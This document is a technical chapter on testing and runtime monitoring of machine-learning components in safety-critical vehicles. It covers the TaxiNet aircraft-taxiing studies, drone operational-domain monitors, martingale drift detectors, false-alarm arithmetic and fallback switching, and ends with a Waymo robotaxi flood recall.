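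Suppose one taxi run in 1,000 takes place in fog, and the aircraft fails in 10% of foggy runs and never in clear air. The true failure rate is 1 in 10,000, so ordinary random testing would need about 10,000 runs to produce one failure. The tester instead makes half of 1,000 runs foggy and sees about 50 failures. Each failure has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002. The weights add up to 0.1, and dividing by 1,000 gives the correct rate of 1 in 10,000.

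The saving depends on knowing where the failures are. A single failure in clear air would have a weight of 0.999/0.5, or about 2, and raise the estimate from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 480. Even if the tester sees no failures in the 500 clear runs, that is too few runs to rule out a failure rate of half a percent in clear air. The precise estimate therefore covers only the failures the tester expected.

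### What clean tests establish

Stanford AI Lab lists as an open problem how confident one can be that a system is safe when testing has found no failures. There is no general answer for a guided search, but the calculation is short when the runs are independent and drawn at random from a fixed distribution.

If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n clean runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p for which this chance is 5%:

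(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded up slightly. If the failure rate were higher than 3 divided by the number of runs, the chance of a clean record would be less than 1 in 20. The 400 clean runs by Julian and colleagues therefore support a failure rate of at most 0.75% in ordinary conditions, and 30,000 clean runs would support one of at most 1 in 10,000.

That figure is an average over all the conditions tested. Suppose a tester divides the operational design domain into 100 cells, by light, weather and position, and makes 300 runs in each. The bound for each cell is 3/300, or 1 in 100. This is consistent with the overall bound, because a cell with a failure rate of 1 in 100 that receives 1% of the runs adds only 1 in 10,000 to the average. But if half the runs at an airport fall in that cell, the failure rate at that airport could be 1 in 200.

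Even 1 in 100 is too optimistic if all 100 bounds must hold at once. Each has a 5% risk of being wrong, and the risks add up. To keep the combined risk at 5%, each bound can have only a 0.05% risk. The 3 in 3/300 then becomes the natural logarithm of 2,000, or 7.6, and the bound rises to 7.6/300, about 1 in 40.

One failure ends the clean record, and the count has to start again once engineers have fixed the fault.

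### Level set estimation

Unlike a failure rate, level set estimation maps which conditions are dangerous. It looks for the boundary where the safety score crosses zero by fitting a statistical model, usually a Gaussian process, to the scores from the runs so far. The model predicts a score μ for every untested condition, with a standard deviation σ that is small near tested conditions and large far from them.

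A condition counts as safe if μ − 1.96σ is above zero, and as unsafe if μ + 1.96σ is below zero. Otherwise it is undetermined. A common rule for choosing the next test is to pick the condition with the highest value of

1.96σ − |μ|

This favours conditions that are close to the suspected boundary or about which little is known. Here is an invented example for TaxiNet.

| Time | Predicted score μ | Standard deviation σ | 1.96σ − \|μ\| | Label |
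|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 am | 1.0 | 0.2 | −0.61 | Safe |
| 1 pm | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.49 | Undetermined |
| 4 pm | −0.8 | 0.6 | 0.38 | Undetermined |

The next run is at 1 pm. Another run at 10 am would add almost no information, though a random tester would be just as likely to choose it.

A simplified case shows how many tests this can save. Suppose an aircraft passes every test before a certain time between 6 am and 6 pm and fails every test after it, and the tester wants to find that time. If the tester always tests the midpoint of the remaining interval, ten tests narrow the 720 minutes down to 0.7. Ten tests at random times would leave an average gap of about 130 minutes between the last pass and the first failure, and narrowing it to 0.7 minutes would take about 2,000.

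The relative saving shrinks as the number of conditions grows. With six conditions and ten values for each, a boundary that cuts straight across one condition would still touch 100,000 of the million combinations. Testing only those would still take far too many runs, so in practice the statistical model has to estimate most of the boundary.

The model can estimate scores for untested conditions only if similar conditions have similar scores, and this assumption may be wrong. TaxiNet went badly wrong on a stretch of about 150 metres around the runway intersection. A smooth model with good scores at 1,250 and 1,550 metres might label everything between them safe. The 1.96σ margin doesn't guard against this error, because σ depends on the same assumption of smoothness. The 3/n bound doesn't apply to these tests either, because the program chose them using earlier results.

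### Six conditions for TaxiNet

Fremont and colleagues carried out their TaxiNet study with VerifAI, a toolkit that generates test conditions, runs them in a simulator, scores the results and helps engineers find the causes of failures. A short program describes the range of each condition and how likely each value is. They varied six conditions:

- distance from the centreline, up to 8 metres either side
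- position along the runway, up to 2,000 metres
- heading, up to 30 degrees off
- time of day, from 6 am to 6 pm
- cloud, in six types from clear to stormy
- rain, in a third of the runs

Boeing did not tell the Berkeley researchers which images it had used for training, so they could not aim their tests at known gaps.

Plotting the scores against each condition revealed three problems, one of which was the afternoon shadow. The aircraft also failed consistently in the early morning, when the light was dim. At 8 am, it performed much worse under dark cloud than under a clear sky, but at 2 pm it performed worse under a clear sky, because there was no cloud to hide the shadow. Between about 1,350 and 1,500 metres along the runway, the aircraft veered off completely. The airport map shows another runway crossing there, and in the simulated pictures the intersection obscured both the centreline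 and the edge markings.

The researchers then retrained the network on new pictures from the simulator, using as many as Boeing had, and repeated the tests.

| Training pictures | Runs that met the requirement | Runs that left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing's original set | 55.2% | 9.1% |
| Random conditions | 82% | 3.9% |
| Conditions spread evenly by a formula | 83% | 0.6% |
| Extra pictures of the intersection and the start of the runway | 86% | 0.5% |

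Retraining on random conditions made performance consistent throughout the day. The network retrained with the extra pictures in the last row mostly kept the aircraft on the runway at the intersection, although the aircraft still typically strayed several metres. On the rest of the runway, that network did worse than the other two retrained ones.

Training further on the failures alone was less successful. Giving the network trained on random conditions 20% more random pictures raised its success rate from 82% to 85%. Adding the same number of pictures from the conditions that the cross-entropy search had picked out left the rate at 82%, and adding the same number of pictures of the intersection alone lowered it to 73%. After fixing a failure, engineers therefore need to repeat the whole set of tests, not only those that failed.

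Fremont and colleagues consider a 14% failure rate clearly unacceptable for a safety-critical system and point out that TaxiNet is a prototype that nobody intends to deploy.

### Matching the tests to actual use

The 86% success rate depends on how often each condition occurred in the tests. The rate would be different at an airport with little rain, or at one where most aircraft taxi at dawn.

Wiesbrock's technical report *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (September 2026) illustrates the problem with a program that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester would measure an accuracy of 94% with 900 cats and 100 dogs, but 86% with 100 cats and 900 dogs. Germany has about four cats for every three dogs, so the relevant accuracy for a German customer is 90.7%.

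Wiesbrock's remedy is to add probabilities to the description of the operational design domain. The description lists everything that can occur and its properties, and divides each property into classes, such as short, medium and long sections of railway track. Each combination of classes is an abstract test case with an assigned probability.

Nobody could write down all these probabilities by hand, so the engineer specifies only how common each class is by itself and how the properties depend on one another. For example, faster lines tend to have gentler curves. An algorithm then calculates the probabilities of the combinations. To create a test, a program draws a combination at random and picks exact values within its classes. In Wiesbrock's railway example, the program generates tracks of three to seven sections, with signals, weather, stations and road crossings.

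The model also helps with planning. A rule that allows no failures is hard on a good system. If the limit is 1% and the true failure rate is 0.5%, the system has only a 22% chance of getting through the necessary 300 runs without a failure. Wiesbrock gives a standard formula for a test that tolerates some:

n ≥ (z₁√(p(1 − p)) + z₂√(p₀(1 − p₀)))² / (p₀ − p)²

Here p₀ is the limit, p is the failure rate the engineers expect, and z₁ and z₂ depend on the accepted risks of rejecting a good system and approving a bad one. If both risks are 5%, z₁ and z₂ are each 1.645. With the same limit and failure rate, the formula gives about 3,130 runs, ten times as many as the clean test requires.

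Engineers can also reweight old results to match the model. The tester with 900 cats and 100 dogs would count dogs as 3/7 of the total and get the correct 90.7%. But the dog figure comes from only 100 pictures, so the margin of error is about 3.1 percentage points, compared with 1.8 for 1,000 pictures in the right proportions. Reweighting also requires test results for every class.

An average failure rate can hide a class with a dangerously high rate, even if the average reflects actual use. Wiesbrock imagines a train that may miss at most one in 100 million people on the track. It misses one in 10 billion light-skinned people and one in 50 million dark-skinned people. If the two groups are equally common, the average just about meets the requirement. Wiesbrock concludes that each group must meet the limit separately. By the 3/n rule, this would take 300 million tests without a failure for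 each group, which is possible only in a simulator, if at all.

The evidence for the method is still thin. Wiesbrock reports that in earlier experiments even rough statistical models gave significantly better results than combinatorial testing, which covers combinations regardless of how common they are. A research project has used a basic version to test object detection for trains, but Wiesbrock leaves a detailed trial on a specific AI system and a comparison with conventional methods to future work. The railway example also relies on convenient assumptions. It draws many properties with equal probability and leaves out that cars slow down as they approach a crossing, which surely affects the estimate of how often a train will meet a car.

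### Edge cases from language models

Tests that match everyday use contain few unusual situations, so engineers need another way to find them. In *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios*, Hodge, Paterson and Alexander (2026) use language models that run on a laptop. One model reads a description of the system and its requirements and writes test scenarios. A second model criticises them, the first revises them, and a simulator runs the revised scenarios. If the system does badly, the program prompts for similar scenarios. Otherwise, it prompts for something different from the recent ones.

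One experiment used a simulated robot that had to visit numbered tiles in a circular room in the right order without hitting obstacles. Language models and two random generators each produced 512 room layouts, and the robot attempted every layout 50 times. It succeeded in roughly 80% of attempts on the random layouts, but succeeded less often and hit more obstacles on the language models' layouts.

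This may be due more to the number of obstacles than to the models' skill. Their layouts generally had ten obstacles and 20 tiles, the maximum allowed, whereas the random generators used the full range of tile numbers and anything from one or five obstacles upwards. A random generator that always used the maximum would have been a fairer comparison. Some of the language models' layouts had more than ten obstacles, so failures in those layouts lie outside the domain. The models also covered less of the room, often placing obstacles in regular patterns such as circles and diamonds. Hodge and colleagues recommend using the models' layouts to supplement random tests rather than replace them.

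The language model describes each layout in words, which helps engineers group the failures by theme. Two of the three worst layouts had "dense clusters of obstacles near the agent's starting point", which Hodge and colleagues record as a triggering condition. But the descriptions may be wrong about the cause. One of the two layouts was a revision of the other, with fewer obstacles near the start to make it easier. Collisions fell from 144 to 89, but timeouts rose from 2 to 15. To confirm a cause, engineers have to change one thing at a time, as Fremont and colleagues did when they switched off the shadows.

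Nobody knows how often the situations that a language model invents occur in practice. A list of failures found in those situations is therefore useful for falsification, but it cannot provide a failure rate.

### From the simulator to the taxiway

All of these results come from simulators, so they may not carry over to a real vehicle. In the TaxiNet study, for example, the flight simulator seemed to draw no rain below a setting of about 25%, so the researchers left out lighter rain. More runs in that simulator would not have tested how the aircraft performs in drizzle.

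Simulated failures are useful even when the simulation is imperfect, because engineers can investigate them. They are often plausible, since real runways cross and real aircraft cast shadows. Hodge and colleagues cite earlier work in which even a crude simulation exposed bugs in a robot's navigation software. If a simulated failure turns out not to happen in reality, the engineers have only lost some time.

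The reply is much weaker for clean tests. The real failure rate is at most the simulated failure rate plus the share of runs that pass in simulation but fail in reality. Suppose 30,000 clean simulated runs put the simulated rate below 1 in 10,000, and engineers repeat 30 of them, chosen at random, with a real aircraft. If all 30 go well, the share that pass only in simulation could still be almost 10%, and so could the real failure rate. Showing by the same method that this share is below 1 in 10,000 would take 30,000 real runs, as many as would be needed without the simulator.

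Neither taxiing study made such a comparison. Julian and colleagues suggest using a real aircraft to check the simulator's accuracy, but leave this to future work.

In the runs that Fremont and colleagues repeated with the true position, the network's errors had caused every failure, so an easier check could test the network alone. Engineers could tow an aircraft to surveyed points around an intersection, photograph the runway at different times of day, and compare the network's estimates with those it gives for simulated pictures from the same points. The network would not steer the aircraft, so nobody would be at risk. If the estimates differ by more than the controller can tolerate, the simulated runs through that part of the runway are not evidence about the real aircraft, whether they passed or failed.

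## Detecting violated assumptions during operation

Engineers can check some assumptions once, before an aircraft enters service, for example by comparing the network's estimates with surveyed positions. Others can become false while the aircraft is taxiing, for example when clouds clear or a lens gets dirty. A monitor is a program that checks the running system and raises an alarm when an assumption is false or about to become false. It can use only what the system observes at that moment, which often doesn't include everything the assumption covers.

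### What a running system can observe

Some assumptions are directly measurable with a sensor or a clock. Others are inferable from indirect evidence in the system's inputs or outputs. The rest are unobservable during operation, although somebody may be able to check them later.

| Assumption for TaxiNet | Evidence during a taxi run | Group |
|---|---|---|
| The sun is more than 30 degrees above the horizon | Date, time and place | Directly measurable |
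| The taxi speed is at most 5 metres a second | Wheel sensors | Directly measurable |
| The lens is clean | The number of sharp edges in the picture | Inferable |
| New pictures resemble the calibration pictures | How unusual recent pictures are | Inferable |
| The network's estimates are within 1 metre and 5 degrees | None without a second source of position | Unobservable |
| The tyres grip as well as the model assumes | None until the aircraft brakes or turns | Unobservable |

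The grouping depends on the equipment. A precise satellite receiver would make the network's error measurable, and a broken rain sensor makes rain unobservable. *From Operational Design Domain to Runtime Monitoring of AI-based Aviation Systems*, by Torens, Gupta and colleagues, points out that an engineer can easily write "cobblestone" into a domain description, but a sensor may not be able to tell it from concrete. Engineers can break some concepts down into measurements, for example by defining light rain with upper limits on drop size and rainfall rate. Torens, Gupta and colleagues conclude that nobody can safely use the learned component if no sensor can determine whether a condition holds. A monitor should therefore treat a missing reading as a violation.

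Designers can protect some assumptions with a margin when the system can't check them in advance. The car in the earlier braking example needs 50 metres to stop from 20 metres a second if its brakes slow it by 5 metres a second every second, but it can't measure the road's grip before it brakes. If a slippery road could reduce that rate to 4, designers can assume 4 everywhere and require a gap of 60 metres. The guarantee then no longer depends on knowing the grip, but the car has to keep the extra 10 metres on dry roads too.

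We can set a margin only if we know how bad the unobserved condition can get. Otherwise, the remaining option is a later audit. In its guidance, EASA asks applicants to record enough data to explain the system's behaviour afterwards. An airport could store TaxiNet's pictures and estimates and compare them each evening with an accurate record of the aircraft's track. This would be too late to protect the run in which the violation happened, but it can prevent a repeat on later runs.

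### Rules generated from a domain description

The simplest monitor compares measurements with limits. Torens, Gupta and colleagues generate such a monitor from a description of the operational design domain.

An engineer draws the domain as a tree of parameters, each with a lower and an upper limit. For a drone that looks for people at a landing site, the altitude limits are 20 and 50 metres, with warning limits at 25 and 45. The drawing tool exports the tree as a structured text file, and a second program turns every limit into a *trigger*, a condition with a message attached, written in the monitoring language RTLola. An interpreter evaluates each trigger on each new reading, either during a flight or afterwards on a recorded log.

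Somebody still has to match each parameter in the description to a column in the drone's log by hand, and the two may use different units. The log gives altitude in millimetres above sea level, whereas the description uses metres above the ground. In the published example, the trigger for the 20-metre limit fires at 200, which fits an airfield 180 metres above sea level. With the same triggers at an airfield 150 metres above sea level, the drone could fly 60 metres above the ground, read 210, and raise no alarm. The connection between a rule and the sensors therefore needs verification, even when the rule is so simple that it hardly needs any itself.

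### Twelve flights over mannequins

The same drone task provides evidence on whether monitoring a domain is worthwhile. *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components* (Torens, Jünger and colleagues, 2025) describes flights from October 2022 at the German Aerospace Center's test site near Cochstedt. A six-rotor drone stood in for an air taxi, which must not land if anybody is on the landing pad. An onboard neural network searched images from a downward-facing camera for people, and the tests used mannequins instead of real people.

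The researchers set wide limits for the aircraft and narrower ones for the network, based on its training data and their own judgment.

| Condition | Limits for the aircraft | Limits for the network |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | 0 to 100 metres | 20 to 50 metres |
| Speed | 0 to 15 metres a second | 0 to 10 metres a second |
| Camera tilt | 45 degrees either way | 10 degrees either way |

All 12 flights used the same waypoints. Six of them deliberately broke the network's limits, for example by flying at 80 metres, flying at 15 metres a second, or tilting the camera 45 degrees. The camera took 6,993 pictures, and the researchers labelled a random 587 of them by hand.

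| Pictures | Precision (share of reported people who were there) | Recall (share of people present whom the network found) |
|---|---|---|
| All labelled pictures | 0.74 | 0.51 |
| Only those within the network's limits | 0.96 | 0.87 |

All six flights that broke the network's limits stayed within the aircraft's, so a monitor that checked only the aircraft's limits would have raised no alarm. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) reports that some monitors in the literature check conditions of the whole system, such as the vehicle's state, while others check the learned component's inputs directly. The six flights are a good argument for giving the component its own limits.

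The size of the improvement is less informative, because it depends on how far outside the limits the researchers chose to fly. A recall of 0.87 also means that the network missed about one person in eight. Looking at three pictures would lower the chance of missing a given person to about 0.2% if the misses were independent, but the network will probably miss someone in all three if their clothes match the concrete.

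The network's limits also exclude the last 20 metres of every landing. Torens, Jünger and colleagues suggest that the aircraft could hover for a few seconds and examine the site before continuing. Nobody could rely on the network to detect a person who walked onto the pad after that. In these tests, the monitor was not connected to the autopilot, and the pilot was the fallback. A warning light came on when the monitor rejected pictures, and a counter showed how many it had rejected in the last 30 seconds.

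### Signs of a bad picture

Altitude and speed don't reveal a dirty lens, so the drone carried a second monitor that calculated each picture's brightness, colour saturation, entropy (a measure of how varied the pixel values are, used in place of contrast) and share of pixels on an edge.

For the last flight, the researchers stuck three layers of transparent tape over the lens. Brightness, saturation and entropy hardly changed, but the edge share was at most 0.01 with the tape and at least 0.1 without it. Any threshold between those values would have separated the two sets of pictures perfectly. However, the test covered only one kind of blur over one airfield, and a sharp picture of a bare surface might also contain few edges.

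A detector of this type looks for *out-of-distribution* inputs, which differ from the training data. With several numbers per picture, it can set a limit for each, or it can calculate one distance that takes their relations into account. The drone's monitor used the Mahalanobis distance for this. For two numbers, each expressed in standard deviations from its average, with a correlation of r, it is

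d = √((x² − 2rxy + y²) / (1 − r²))

Suppose brightness and edge share have a correlation of 0.8 in the training pictures, so brighter pictures usually show more edges. A picture one standard deviation above average in both has a Mahalanobis distance of 1.05 from the training average. A picture one standard deviation above average in brightness but one below in edge share has a distance of 3.16. Separate limits at two standard deviations would accept both pictures, although the second is very unusual.

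### Monitors learned from simulated runs

Both of the drone's monitors check whether conditions are normal. A learned monitor can instead predict failure directly, if there are examples of failed runs to train it on. In *Formal Analysis of AI-Based Autonomy*, Torfah, Junges and colleagues (2021) built such a monitor for TaxiNet with VerifAI, the toolkit that Fremont and colleagues had used to test TaxiNet.

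The program simulates many taxi runs and records everything that happens. It then deletes whatever a real aircraft could not observe reliably. Torfah and colleagues suggest also leaving out the camera pictures and the network's output, because the monitor is supposed to check these. Next, the program cuts each run into short segments so that the monitor depends only on recent events.

Each segment gets a label based on what happens after it. The aircraft was required to get within 2.5 metres of the centreline in 10 seconds and stay there. The program skipped the 5 time steps after the segment and examined the next 10. If the aircraft met the requirement in at least 8 of those 10, the program labelled the segment safe. The 5 skipped steps are the *prediction horizon*, which should be long enough for the fallback to act. The label can use the aircraft's true position, which is available from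 the simulator. The survey *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (2023) explains that the requirement can refer to events that the monitored system can't observe.

Finally, a learning algorithm searches for a rule that predicts the labels from the observable conditions. Torfah and colleagues used decision trees, which apply a series of simple tests, such as whether it is after noon. They weighted the mistakes so that the trees would miss fewer dangerous situations but give more false alarms.

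No tree can fit such data perfectly, because two runs with identical observations may end differently. If one of two runs at 2 pm under a clear sky leaves the runway, a conservative program labels both as unsafe, and the monitor then raises an alarm whenever those conditions recur. The data also has 6,144 possible combinations of 16 times of day, 6 types of cloud, 4 levels of rain, 8 starting positions, and skid marks or none. The study had 500 simulated runs, so the tree had to generalise from a small share of these combinations.

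The first monitor used only the weather, the time and the starting position. It raised alarms mainly between noon and 6 pm under clear skies, when the aircraft's shadow caused the network to make errors and the aircraft left the runway in most simulations. Even with this monitor, the aircraft often left the runway near the markers 1,000 feet along it, where black skid marks covered the centreline. The second monitor also received information about skid marks over the last 10 time steps. After 10 steps on a marked stretch, it handed control to a stand-in for a human pilot, who steered back to the centre. TaxiNet resumed control once the aircraft had passed the marks.

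Torfah and colleagues illustrate this with example runs but report no rates of missed or false alarms. The simulator also supplied the information about skid marks, but a real aircraft would need an up-to-date map of them or another camera-based detector, which could fail for the same reasons as TaxiNet.

The same group later automated the search for better monitors, using a simulated car that steers by camera. After each round of learning, the search program tested the monitor on about 160 new runs and added the monitor's false and missed alarms to the training data. Without a monitor, the car left its lane at a rate of 21%. Monitors that used only rain, cloud and the sun's angle did not converge, however many examples the program added. Adding the car's location reduced both missed and false alarms, because many failures happened at junctions and sharp turns. As with TaxiNet, adding a new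 type of observation helped more than adding examples of the existing types.

### Betting against exchangeability

A monitor can also test the assumption of no distribution shift, which conformal calibration relies on. A run of unusual pictures is much stronger evidence of a shift than a single one, which proves little because ordinary conditions also produce some. A *martingale* can combine the evidence from the whole run. In probability theory, a martingale is a quantity that on average neither grows nor shrinks, like a player's money in a fair game.

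The monitor scores each new picture for strangeness, for example by how badly a network trained on normal pictures reconstructs it. If there are 99 calibration pictures, the monitor counts how many of their scores are at least as high as the new one, adds 1, and divides by 100 to get the *p-value*. A typical picture gets a p-value of around 0.5, and one stranger than all 99 gets 0.01.

The monitor starts with M = 1 and multiplies M by a factor for each picture. One possible factor is 0.5/√p, which is greater than 1 if p is below 0.25 and less than 1 if p is above 0.25. If the new pictures are like the old ones, every p-value is equally likely and the average factor is 1 (slightly less with only 99 calibration pictures), so M has no tendency to grow.

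| Picture | Calibration scores at least as high | p | Factor | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63 | 0.64 | 0.625 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 24 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.04 | 2.5 | 1.6 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.01 | 5 | 7.8 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.01 | 5 | 39 |

The alarm sounds when M exceeds τ, a threshold the engineer chooses. With τ = 20, it sounds at the fifth picture. If the p-values are independent and evenly spread, the chance that M ever exceeds 20 is at most 1 in 20, however long the run lasts, just as a player who starts a fair game with one coin has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever holding 20.

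The factor 0.5/√p is one of a family, εp^(ε−1), with ε = 0.5. Smaller values of ε bet more heavily on very small p-values. Nobody knows in advance which bet will work best, so Koutsoukos, in *Assurance Monitoring in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, averages over all of them:

M = ∫₀¹ ∏ εpᵢ^(ε−1) dε

For the five pictures in the table, this gives about 22, so the alarm still goes off. Koutsoukos calculates p-values without the added 1, so a picture stranger than every calibration picture has a p-value of 0. That single picture makes M infinite and sets off the alarm, unless the program sets a minimum p-value.

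Camera images violate the independence condition because each closely resembles the one before. Koutsoukos warns that M would then keep growing even in normal conditions. One remedy is to multiply only the factors from the last N images, which assumes that images taken over such a short time differ mainly by random noise.

But the assumption is doubtful. Suppose an aircraft passes a harmless patch of tarmac, and ten nearly identical pictures each get a p-value of 0.1, meaning that one normal picture in ten is at least that strange. Each picture's factor is only 1.58, but the ten factors multiply to 98, far above the threshold. Each new window also adds a chance of a false alarm, so the 1-in-20 limit no longer holds for the whole run.

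Another method uses the reconstructing network to generate N random variations of each picture, which gives a separate M for every picture. A running total S adds M − δ for each picture and never drops below zero. With δ = 2 and an alarm at S > 20, four successive pictures with M = 8 raise S from 0 to 6, 12, 18 and 24, so the alarm goes off only at the fourth. Engineers set δ and the alarm threshold from experience, and the method lacks the guarantee of the simple martingale.

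### Unfamiliar pictures and failing systems

Koutsoukos reports a test on airport pictures from Boeing. The detector was trained on 23,403 pictures of aircraft and ground vehicles and calibrated on another 5,841. The test set had 3,249 pictures of these familiar objects and 1,135 of people, who were absent from the training data. Given a random picture of a person and a random picture of a familiar object, the detector gave the picture of the person the higher score about 85% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

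This measures how well the detector recognises unfamiliar pictures, not whether an alarm comes before a system failure. The tape experiment has the same limit. It showed that the edge share separated blurred from sharp pictures, but it didn't measure how many mannequins the network missed because of the blur.

An invented example shows how far the two measures can differ. Of 1,000 taxi runs, 100 are in unfamiliar conditions, and 20 of those fail. Another 10 failures occur among the 900 familiar runs, for instance because a familiar shadow falls across the line. A detector that flagged every unfamiliar run and nothing else would have a perfect score for detecting unfamiliarity, but it would miss a third of the failures, and 80 of its 100 alarms would interrupt runs that would have gone well.

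The strength of the shift signal in Lee's supply-chain data was almost unrelated to the coverage lost, and disagreement between networks predicted TaxiNet's dangerous states poorly. A fair comparison of detectors should therefore run the whole system and count the failures each detector catches in time and the successful runs it interrupts. The detector trained on pictures from backward reachable tubes comes closer to this standard, because its labels record whether the aircraft would leave the runway.

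### Why most alarms can be false

Even an accurate monitor gives mostly false alarms if violations are rare. Suppose a monitor detects 95% of violations and raises a false alarm in 1% of the intervals without one. If one interval in 1,000 contains a violation, then over a million intervals the monitor detects 950 violations and raises 9,990 false alarms, so about 91% of its alarms are false.

| | Intervals | Alarms |
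|---|---|---|
| With a violation | 1,000 | 950 |
| Without a violation | 999,000 | 9,990 |

Of the 10,940 alarms, 950 (8.7%) are real. Detecting every violation would raise that share to only 9.1%. To make half the alarms real, engineers would have to cut the false alarm rate from 1% to about 0.095%.

The same monitor's alarms are much more reliable where violations are common. If one interval in ten contains a violation, as might happen on sunny afternoons, 91% of its alarms are real. A figure for the reliability of alarms is therefore meaningless without the conditions in which it was measured. The share of alarms that prevent an accident is lower than the share that are real, because a violated assumption need not cause a failure.

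If the monitor checks once a second, it makes 300 checks and raises about three false alarms in a five-minute taxi run. Torfah and colleagues note that people tend to disregard a monitor that raises many alarms, which defeats its purpose. Yet they also recommend accepting extra false alarms in order to miss fewer dangers. When dangers are rare, this can quickly lead to many extra false alarms for each additional danger caught.

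Waiting for two alarms in a row reduces false alarms, but how much depends on whether the monitor's mistakes are independent. If they were, the false alarm rate would fall to 0.01%, the detection rate for violations that last at least two intervals would fall only to about 90%, and 90% of the alarms would be real. But whatever causes a false alarm, such as a strange patch of tarmac, is often still there a second later. If half of all false alarms continue into the next interval, the false alarm rate falls only to 0.5%, and about 15% of the alarms are real.

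False alarms can also be dangerous. Torens, Jünger and colleagues consider an air taxi that wrongly detects a person on the landing pad. It can fly to another site without harm, as long as one is available. They add that many simultaneous false detections in several places could amount to a denial-of-service attack. A monitor that keeps sending aircraft to their fallbacks would have the same effect.

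### Switching to a fallback in time

The effect of an alarm depends on what takes over. In the *Simplex architecture*, which Torfah and colleagues describe, a decision module switches between an advanced controller, which does the normal work, and a simpler, verified controller. For TaxiNet, the advanced controller is the one that uses the network, the decision module is the monitor, and the simple controller could stop the aircraft or ask the pilot to steer.

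The simple controller works only if it takes over early enough. Suppose TaxiNet's aircraft is moving at 5 metres per second and pointing 10 degrees away from the centreline, so it drifts outwards at 0.87 metres per second. The monitor needs one second to raise the alarm, and the pilot needs four more to take over, during which time the aircraft drifts 4.3 metres. The pilot then brakes at 2.5 metres per second squared, which takes two seconds and adds 0.9 metres of drift, for a total of 5.2 metres. For the aircraft to stop within the 8-metre limit, the problem must become detectable while the aircraft is no more than 2.8 metres from the centreline.

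If the alarm applies the brakes automatically, the aircraft drifts only 1.7 metres in total, so it can be up to 6.3 metres from the line when the trouble starts. Replacing the pilot with automatic brakes more than doubles this distance with the same monitor. This works because an aircraft can stop safely while taxiing, though not in flight.

Gathering evidence also delays detection. Koutsoukos describes a simulated car that approaches a stopped one at 90 to 100 kilometres an hour, from about 100 metres away, and takes 20 pictures a second. If a martingale is computed over ten pictures, replacing them all with new ones takes half a second. At 100 kilometres an hour, the car travels 14 metres in that time.

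Warning limits are one way to gain time, but because they are set as distances, the time they give depends on speed. A drone with a warning at 45 metres and a limit at 50 has five seconds to react if it climbs at 1 metre per second, but one second if it climbs at 5 metres per second. Torens, Jünger and colleagues point out that ASTM F3269, an industry standard for such architectures, leaves the choice of switching thresholds to the user.

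The system needs a separate rule for switching back to the network. If it switches back as soon as conditions return to normal, an aircraft flying close to a limit may keep switching between controllers. Waiting until conditions are well within the warning limits prevents this. A stricter rule keeps the network off for the rest of the trip after one violation, but a network that often left its domain would then be unavailable much of the time.

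The fallback also has assumptions. The pilot must be awake and trained for the handover, and the brakes must work. If the monitor, the network and the fallback share a computer, one fault can disable all three. The German flight tests were meant to measure the effect of filtering, so they did not use independent hardware for the network and its monitors.

### Does a monitor need a monitor?

Christensen and colleagues left out neural-network detectors on the grounds that a learned detector would need its own operational design domain. This is a serious objection to learned monitors in general, because a detector of unfamiliar pictures has to work on pictures that were absent from its training. A second monitor that checks whether the first is within its domain would need a domain as well.

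A monitor can be easier to verify than the system it watches. TaxiNet has to estimate a position from a picture, while its monitor only gives a yes or no answer from a few measurements. Torfah and colleagues want monitors to be more trustworthy than the system, and recommend forms that people or verification tools can inspect. The argument that monitors are easier to verify is convincing for a small decision tree, but much less so for the reconstructing network, which Koutsoukos describes as comparable in complexity to the network it monitors. Inspection also can't reveal a missing input. A person who read TaxiNet's first decision tree would have found sensible checks on clouds and the time of day, but no sign that it also needed to check for skid marks.

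Conformal calibration limits how often a monitor raises false alarms, however bad the underlying network is, as long as new pictures resemble those used for calibration. If the pictures change, nothing in the calibration ensures that their scores will be unusual. A detector that gave every picture a random score would stay within the limit on false alarms but be useless at detecting shifts.

A third reply is that the monitor and the system only have to fail at different times. If the network makes an error in one interval in 1,000 and the monitor independently misses 5% of those errors, an unnoticed error occurs in one interval in 20,000. Independence is a reasonable assumption if the monitor uses a satellite receiver and the network uses a camera. Torens, Jünger and colleagues cite an earlier demonstration in which Cofer and colleagues used position and inertial sensors, together with a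 vision-based monitor, to catch large deviations by TaxiNet. If the monitor and the network use the same camera and similar training pictures, the monitor may miss far more than 5% of the network's errors, because the same shadow can cause errors in both.

Given this objection, a learned monitor can't be the sole basis of a guarantee unless somebody verifies it as thoroughly as any other safety-critical part. The chain of monitors has to end in something that doesn't depend on training, such as a fixed limit on a measured position. A learned monitor can be useful alongside such a limit because it may raise the alarm earlier, while the aircraft is still near the line.

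If either of two independent monitors can trigger the fallback, and each has the detection and false alarm rates from the example above, together they detect 99.75% of violations instead of 95%. But they also raise almost twice as many false alarms, so the share of alarms that are real falls from 8.7% to 4.8%.

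## Robotaxis on flooded and closed roads

A monitor's alarm helps only if the system responds correctly. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo robotaxi in San Antonio, Texas, detected floodwater on the road and slowed down, but still drove into it. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, runs driverless taxis in more than ten American cities.

Waymo's recalls over flooded roads and closed freeway lanes show that a robotaxi system can fail at several points. The company may define the operational design domain to include conditions its cars can't handle. A car may fail to detect such a condition, or detect it but misjudge whether it is safe to continue. It may also respond in a way that doesn't help.

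### The flood in San Antonio

American manufacturers have to report safety recalls to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the road safety regulator. The chronology in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) is therefore Waymo's own account, not the result of an investigation.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 April | An empty car reaches an impassable flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. It detects water that may be impassable and continues at reduced speed |
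| 20 April | Waymo restricts when and where its cars may drive, and applies the limits to all 3,791 affected vehicles |
| 24 April | Waymo's Safety Board decides on a recall |
| 11 May | NHTSA acknowledges the recall and asks for the missing description of the final remedy |

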